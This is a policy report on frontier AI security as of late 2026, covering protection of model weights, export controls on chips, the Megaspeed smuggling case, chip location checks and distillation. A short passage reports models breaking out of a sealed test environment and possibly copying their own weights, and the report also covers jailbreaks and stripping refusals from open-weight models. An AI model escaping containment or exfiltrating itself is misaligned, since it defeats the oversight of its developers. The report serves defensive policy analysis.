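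A thief could halve the time to five days by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, and may not mind if this makes the model slightly worse. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful. The limit does little against distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

A popular public service is harder to protect this way. If 500 million users each received 4 kilobytes of text a day, roughly 700 words, the service would send out two terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. The company could spread the users over 20 sites, each with a daily limit of 100 gigabytes. But a thief with access to all 20 could take a different piece from each and copy the whole model in half a day.

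This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues say their version assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. That is more likely to be true of a model that only the company's own staff use. Even then, an employee could carry a terabyte out of the building on a small drive, so the limit also depends on physical security.

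### How well the leading developers protect their weights

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises safeguards, including security controls, during the development of models rated Critical, even if it never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes this as an apparent exception among safety frameworks, but finds the details of the extra controls vague or missing. Since the two Astra models were rated Critical, the promise has applied to models that OpenAI sells.

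Anthropic has been more open about its limits. In its August risk report, the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

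On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that this was "well below what you need" against a state such as China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

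Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. Lisa Thiergart, the lead author of the draft SL5 standard, estimated in the talk *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She added that nobody had stated this publicly.

These estimates may rest on the same conversations and documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence because a company has little reason to understate its own security. But the admission only covers which attackers Anthropic can't stop, and doesn't confirm that Anthropic has fully reached SL3. No independent audit of either company's weight security appears to be public.

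Anthropic uses some measures from higher levels. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February risk report described a list of approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. It also described limits on outgoing data, but the network enforces them, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. Anthropic says a company-wide effort begun in April cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. These steps are useful, but to reach SL4 the company would need all the SL3 measures and the remaining SL4 ones.

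No theft of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights is publicly known, though both companies have had security lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Contractors also gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview this spring but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The absence of a known theft is only slightly reassuring, because most advanced hacking operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

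A company's security level can also fall without any change to its defences. RAND based its groups on what attackers could do in 2024. A criminal gang with a strong AI model may now manage attacks that only a state could have carried out then.

The models themselves are another possible threat. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment in July, and a model that can do that might also try to copy its own weights. Anthropic now treats the risk that its models could hack their way out of its systems as a security problem, as it does theft.

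*Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends that companies start with the models they use internally. Some of these have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have trained others to misbehave in order to study them. Companies may never test such models for dangerous capabilities because they don't plan to release them. The paper proposes that companies keep a full inventory and apply stricter security to any internal model that is riskier than their best public one. This security should withstand at least the attackers in RAND's fourth group.

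### What SL5 would take

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public.

Under the draft, a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

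AI agents could still do research under these rules. A model inside an enclave would write the experiments, which would run on confined machines outside it. But training one model across several sites might become impractical, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. RAND gave a similar estimate in 2024, when it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that the most advanced measures might take about five years. But the draft leaves large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state's attack. Secure buildings and new chips take years to design, so a company that waits for the answers will probably miss the target.

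Even meeting the target may be too late. The draft is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

An isolated network also can't serve the public. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and called for hardware that would answer requests without exposing the weights. Until such hardware exists, a company that releases a model from an SL5 network has to put a copy of the weights somewhere less secure and accept a higher risk of theft.

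### What the US government offers

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order on testing. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, but one provision covers protecting the companies' technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies.

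The agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises that simulate attacks, help vet staff, and improve the physical and digital security of data centres. They may also give AI companies technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA is to carry out its part through its AI Security Center.

This help could fill some of the biggest gaps. The NSA knows more than any company about how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and government vetting can use records that private employers can't see. But the memorandum sets no minimum level of security, and companies can decline to take part. It doesn't require the agencies to publish what the partnerships achieve, though the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress may oversee them. The memorandum also doesn't mention CAISI, which could check whether a company's protection matches the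 abilities CAISI finds in its models.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Vidhi Santosh Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. The two proposals complement each other, because a company can hardly defend itself against methods that only the government knows about.

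The security duty in the EU's AI Act doesn't specify a RAND security level. A stricter law could tie the required level to a model's dangerous abilities and have outside experts try to steal the weights. Such a test would reveal more than a checklist, and RAND warns that rigid requirements can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. The law should also require companies to report any theft promptly, which California's law does not do.

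### Cost, speed and concentration of power

Better security is expensive. Anthropic paused work on most new product features during its security effort this spring, and secure buildings and custom chips would cost far more. The largest developers can probably afford it, since investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Smaller companies might not be able to, which is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to models that a state would seriously try to steal.

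Delays to research are harder to accept. Isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and restrictions on staff access could all slow development. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without causing such delays. A company that adopts these measures alone may fall behind its competitors, but without them it could suddenly lose its lead if a rival stole its weights. Requiring the same measures of all American companies would reduce the disadvantage among them, though foreign developers would not face the same delays.

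Tight security could also concentrate power. If only a few dozen vetted people can work directly with the strongest models, fewer people could notice misuse by a company's leaders or by the government. Officials who help vet staff might gain influence over whom the company employs.

A company can prevent copying without keeping the model's use secret. Auditors could test a model inside the secure site, and a regulator could receive records of who used it and for what. Two-person approval would restrain executives too, if the rules made no exception for them. Companies would have to add these checks deliberately, because defences against theft don't stop someone with authorised access from misusing the model without copying it.

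## Controlling chips and cloud computing

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and a company that wants to train a rival model needs far more of them. Governments can try to control who buys advanced chips, where the chips go after the sale, and who rents time on them. Most of the rules on this are American because American companies design most advanced chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

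Chips are easier to track than model files, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A few companies also control the supply. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these three companies can affect most of the world's supply, though this influence will weaken as Huawei and other Chinese firms make better chips.

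Frontier training also takes chips in bulk. Take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York. An Nvidia H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and a large training run might use 40% of that in practice. One chip would need

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 7,900 years. To finish in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 chips, plus the buildings and power to run them. It is hard to hide an order of that size. A few hundred chips are much easier to hide, and a smuggler can build up a large stock from small shipments.

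### US export rules as of December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Jeffrey Kessler heads, grants export licences and investigates violations. The Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases.

| Who or where the chips are for | What the seller needs | Since |
|---|---|---|
| China, chips up to roughly the H200's level | A licence, which BIS considers case by case | January 2026 |
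| Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operate | A licence | November 2023 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | A licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with US headquarters | November 2026 |
| Foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | A licence | November 2026 |

The January rule loosened the controls. BIS used to presume it would refuse a licence for such chips, but according to the Federal Register (2026), it now considers applications for those with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists strict conditions, including certification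 that the United States has enough supply, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards on who the customer is and who gets remote access.

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But until November, the company could rent the same chips abroad, because BIS did not treat remote use as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which the chips could not have been shipped without a licence.

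The new rule took effect on 19 November. It controls the shipment of chips to the data centre instead of redefining remote use as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to the combined total for data centres that are networked to work as one.

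An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. Running at 40% of capacity, 760 H200s would take about a year to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from quickly training a frontier model at a single foreign site without a licence.

Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against companies that want to buy the next generation of chips. The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

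The same rule formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. The repeal removed an export category for certain model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that one critic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting the company Megaspeed sooner.

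### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect it helped get such chips to China.

The Justice Department published the government's account in November, in the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

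The New York Times gave a less flattering account, retold in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given him permission. Most of this comes from unnamed officials. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book" and transferred the case at the Justice Department's request.

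On 8 December prosecutors unsealed new charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw and Chang had faced charges since March, according to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The case involves employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker.

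According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that server orders were really for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The conspirators allegedly showed US inspectors replicas after the real servers had gone to China. Prosecutors also say that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

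Nobody has published an official count of the chips that Megaspeed allegedly diverted. Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, values the whole alleged server scheme, of which Megaspeed was one part, at $2.5 billion. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 62,000 chips. This is nearly twice the number needed for the three-month training run above, though some of the servers may not have reached China. A headline in The Information links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some sales twice.

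Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December and testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Senators asked about smuggling, sales to Megaspeed and Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

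Huang said in his prepared statement for the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by the end of the day Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Meeks did not say that the admission covered Megaspeed.

| Point | Where it stood on 8 December |
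|---|---|
| Nvidia sold to Megaspeed and stopped in June 2025 | Nvidia and the government agree |
| Some Nvidia chips reached China | Huang conceded it, according to Meeks |
| Shao's companies hid orders for Megaspeed and Chinese customers | Prosecutors allege it |
| Replicas deceived US inspectors | Prosecutors allege it |
| When Huang learned that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed | Huang and Nvidia's lawyer disagree |

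Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he told Jensen Huang about Megaspeed "right away", while Huang said he found out "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

### What went wrong after the sale

Nvidia's check on its customer was weak, even if every allegation in the indictment is false. Teter said that Megaspeed had raised no "red flags", although it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A young company may well have no revenue, but then someone else must be paying for chips on this scale, and the seller should find out who.

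The government was slow too. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, which would have told it to get a licence before selling more. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, yet apparently sent Nvidia none during an investigation that began in 2024. Officials may have let the sales continue to avoid alerting the suspects. Gioino reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked for a list of all the letters sent since January 2025.

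Inspections can also fail when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. In a separate case from 2025, the Justice Department alleged that smugglers used straw buyers, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN" and declared the chips as generic computer parts. Customs officers who relied on labels and paperwork would have missed the chips.

The government points to its prosecutions. Before the December indictment, it had already charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. The charges may deter some smugglers, but they don't show what share of smuggling the government catches. They also don't recover the chips, and a chip smuggled in 2024 may be used for years before its seller goes on trial.

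### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification would let a seller or regulator check on chips after delivery, without visiting them. One method works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and records where the buyer says it will use the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted.
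3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
5. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 200 × delay ÷ 2.

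If a server in Singapore gets a reply 4 milliseconds after contacting a chip over fibre, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and 17 milliseconds even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light.

The method tends to overestimate distance because cables don't run straight, and every millisecond that a router or the chip adds to the delay extends the limit by 100 kilometres. It is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but much less useful in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, unless a server is very close by.

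A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. Faking a nearby location would therefore require extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the server, which is difficult, but a state could attempt it. Disconnecting the chip is simpler. The server then gets no reply, and someone has to decide whether the cause is smuggling, a power cut or a customer who runs an isolated network for security. A location check also doesn't detect a user in Beijing who rents a chip in Singapore.

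Still, the check would have helped against the trick that prosecutors describe, because a replica server may look right to an inspector but has no genuine key to sign the reply with.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Honest data centres could use it to keep track of their stock, but smugglers would not install it, so it would help against smuggling only if the law required it.

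### The Chip Security Act

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law, so that someone can reliably check whether the chips have gone to a forbidden destination.

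Besides a timed signal, the options for the mechanism include facility inspections and company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose, and a single option could be enough.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say that they must be random or unannounced. This is a serious gap because a company with notice has time to borrow chips or set up replicas. A company's own statement would be even weaker evidence than an announced audit, since its signers are the people under suspicion. The department could fix both problems when it writes the rules by requiring signed replies from every chip and surprise visits to sites where chips stop replying.

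The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

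If Foster's account is right, it is hard to defend calling the method infeasible, though it is fair to call it untested. A method that works on a few chips in a laboratory may produce many false alarms across a million chips behind company firewalls. A trial in Singapore and Malaysia would show how often honest customers fail the check, and the bill's one-year period leaves time to run it.

Nvidia has also argued that building "kill switches" or back doors into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. This is a good argument against a remote off switch, but a weaker one against a location check, which requires a chip to sign a number and doesn't let anyone shut the chip down. Foreign customers may still dislike having an American company or agency know where their chips are, so some may buy elsewhere.

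The bill was not yet law on 8 December. It was one of three chip security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott signalled support for stronger restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators expected to finish the text that month.

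### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A company can use chips without smuggling them by renting them through the cloud. At the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of the countries that the November rule covers. Cloud providers can see who rents their machines, so they are well placed to check their customers.

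*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, summarises earlier research in which Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four jobs: securing the hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing the rules. These jobs are easiest with large training runs, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months and a provider can investigate each one. They are harder with requests to a finished model, because the requests come in huge numbers, often from other software, and monitoring them intrudes much more on users' privacy.

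The US government has tried to require some of these checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had not become binding a year later, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the basis for the reporting duty. The revocation also ended a separate requirement for developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

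The November rule partly overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The rule does not impose a general duty to report large training runs, but operators of data centres abroad will have to know who ultimately owns their customers to keep buying American chips.

Nvidia failed to establish who owned Megaspeed. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a third-country company whose real owners are hard to trace, and a provider that checks only the name on the contract would approve the rental. The provider could ask where the customer's money comes from, as banks do, and refuse to rent out hundreds of chips until it gets an answer.

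Customers can also split their orders. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000 chips. If it were the only such customer at each site, no site would exceed the limit. The company would struggle to train one large model across the ten sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each. To spot this, providers or a government office would have to combine records from the different sites.

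The data centre industry also has complaints about the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that some of the rule's statements about whether past arrangements were legal are contestable, and it advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Clearer definitions would help honest operators, who otherwise have to guess whether two sites count as one. But BIS should be careful about raising the threshold, since 760 chips already provide substantial computing power for running a model.

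### Hardware that proves or limits what it computes

An inspector who knows where a chip is and who rents it still doesn't know what it is doing. Some chips can already provide part of this information, because in confidential computing they can prove that they are running approved software. The same kind of proof could show an inspector that a data centre is running the version of a model that testers approved.

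In 2024, researchers at RAND described two proposals for restricting the chips themselves. In one, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed licence, so a smuggled chip would eventually become useless. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, large enough to run a model but too small to train a frontier one.

*Beyond Training* assesses how close such controls are to being usable. It covers 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while they run, and uses the same scale as Ansari's companion study of 20 controls in hardware:

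| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology in production |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing; five to ten years |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea so far |

Fifteen of the 20 controls on running models are in the top group, but the rating covers only the underlying technology. For example, a provider may count its customers' requests to bill them, but a regulator would need a count that the provider couldn't falsify.

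The ratings also depend on who is trying to evade the control. Ansari finds the controls usable when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, but finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person checked seven of the 20, agreeing on five and rating the other two slightly more cautiously. This check reasonably supports the overall pattern but is too small to settle the rating of any single control.

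Fairly soon, then, a regulator could ask cooperative companies for signed proof of what software their chips have loaded. Proving what a training run did, without revealing the model or the data, is much harder. A chip carries out the same multiplications whether it is training a weapons model or a translation tool, so it can't detect a forbidden project from the arithmetic alone. Signed reports from declared chips also can't rule out an undeclared data centre. An agreement between rival states would need both signed reports and a reliable count of chips, which is another reason to find out where existing chips have gone.

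### Why training thresholds are losing force

Thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations give lawmakers a number they can check before a model is finished. But these thresholds count only the computing power used in training, and *Beyond Training* finds that the EU and US rules it examined place no obligation on the computing power used to run a model.

Developers can stay under a training threshold by improving an existing smaller model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding a model instead of training a new one from scratch. They can also use more computation for each answer. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10²⁶ operations of training when a model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The smaller amount of training would be a hundredth of the state threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

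How much work a company can get from a finished model also depends on how many copies it can run. A foreign data centre may provide 760 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. If each word fragment takes 200 billion operations, as it would for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, and the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, they would produce about 375,000 fragments per second. At 50 fragments per second each, 7,500 agents could work around the clock, a quarter of the number that Anthropic had doing research and engineering in August. The same chips would take more than ten years to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

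Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were meant only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A small model that reasons for a long time is still usually weaker than a large one that reasons for just as long, and training compute remains one of the few things a regulator can estimate in advance.

Lawmakers could add a second threshold for the computing power that a company uses to run its models. Cloud providers already measure this for billing, so collecting the data would take little extra work. But a high total might come from a few thousand agents searching for software flaws or from millions of students asking for help with homework, and an official would have to check how the models were being used to tell which.

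## Published weights and copied models

A model's abilities can also leave its developer's control without theft. The developer may publish the weights, or a competitor may collect the model's answers and train its own model on them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

After a developer publishes a model's weights, as after a theft, it can no longer screen sessions, ban users or recall the model. Oversight of these models therefore depends on the decision to publish and on governments' influence over the chips that run the copies. Control over chips does little about small models, many of which run on a laptop.

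UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, sets out several benefits of openness. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so patient data never goes to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine its internals, which some of UK AISI's safety research requires.

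Open models also put pressure on prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors that customers can host themselves (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Attackers have access to the same low prices. A long run on one of UK AISI's practice networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Not depending on a few suppliers matters most to customers outside the United States. In June, the export order on Claude Fable 5 cut off their access to the model within hours, which no government could do with a model they had already downloaded.

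### How far the best open models trail

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compared the models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the lag.

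Epoch's test for whether an open model has caught up with an older leader is generous to open models. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the average lag to six months.

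Other results from 2026 range from four to eight months. They come from UK AISI, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and a finding on cyber ability listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
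| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind vary partly because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Epoch also can't score models that the leading companies haven't released, so the true gap is probably wider than four months.

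An average lag can hide differences in reliability. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, three months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's easier practice network. Kimi K3 also completed it in joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), but in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

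UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into UK AISI's hardest network, came out in September. If the cyber gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear around March or April 2027. This date is an extrapolation, and UK AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

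Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox to write working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Software makers will need to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer that publishes a model can still train it to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved developing an exploit as an agent, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested.

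These results describe the model as Z.ai published it. As with stolen weights, anyone who hosts it can train away its refusals with little data, time or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites UK AISI's 2025 finding that techniques meant to resist such tampering remained insufficient. Refusal training therefore deters casual misuse but should count for little in deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

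Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable than adding safeguards after training, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models were much more resistant to later training on such material than models with safeguards added after training, and they showed no measurable loss of ability in other subjects. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool.

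Those models were tiny by frontier standards. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, and an expert with enough of the removed text could eventually restore it. Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what is needed to attack it.

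### How distillation works

Publication is a choice, but a developer can lose some of a model's abilities while keeping its weights secret. In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can do the same through an ordinary customer account:

1. It writes a large number of prompts on the skills it wants, such as coding.
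2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards the poor answers.
4. It trains the student to produce the rest.

The training in the last step minimises the following quantity over all the saved answers:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next word fragment in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that fragment. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and calculating it doesn't require the teacher's weights.

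A rival can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts and train the student to score higher, or have the teacher write new exercises for the student.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

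| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

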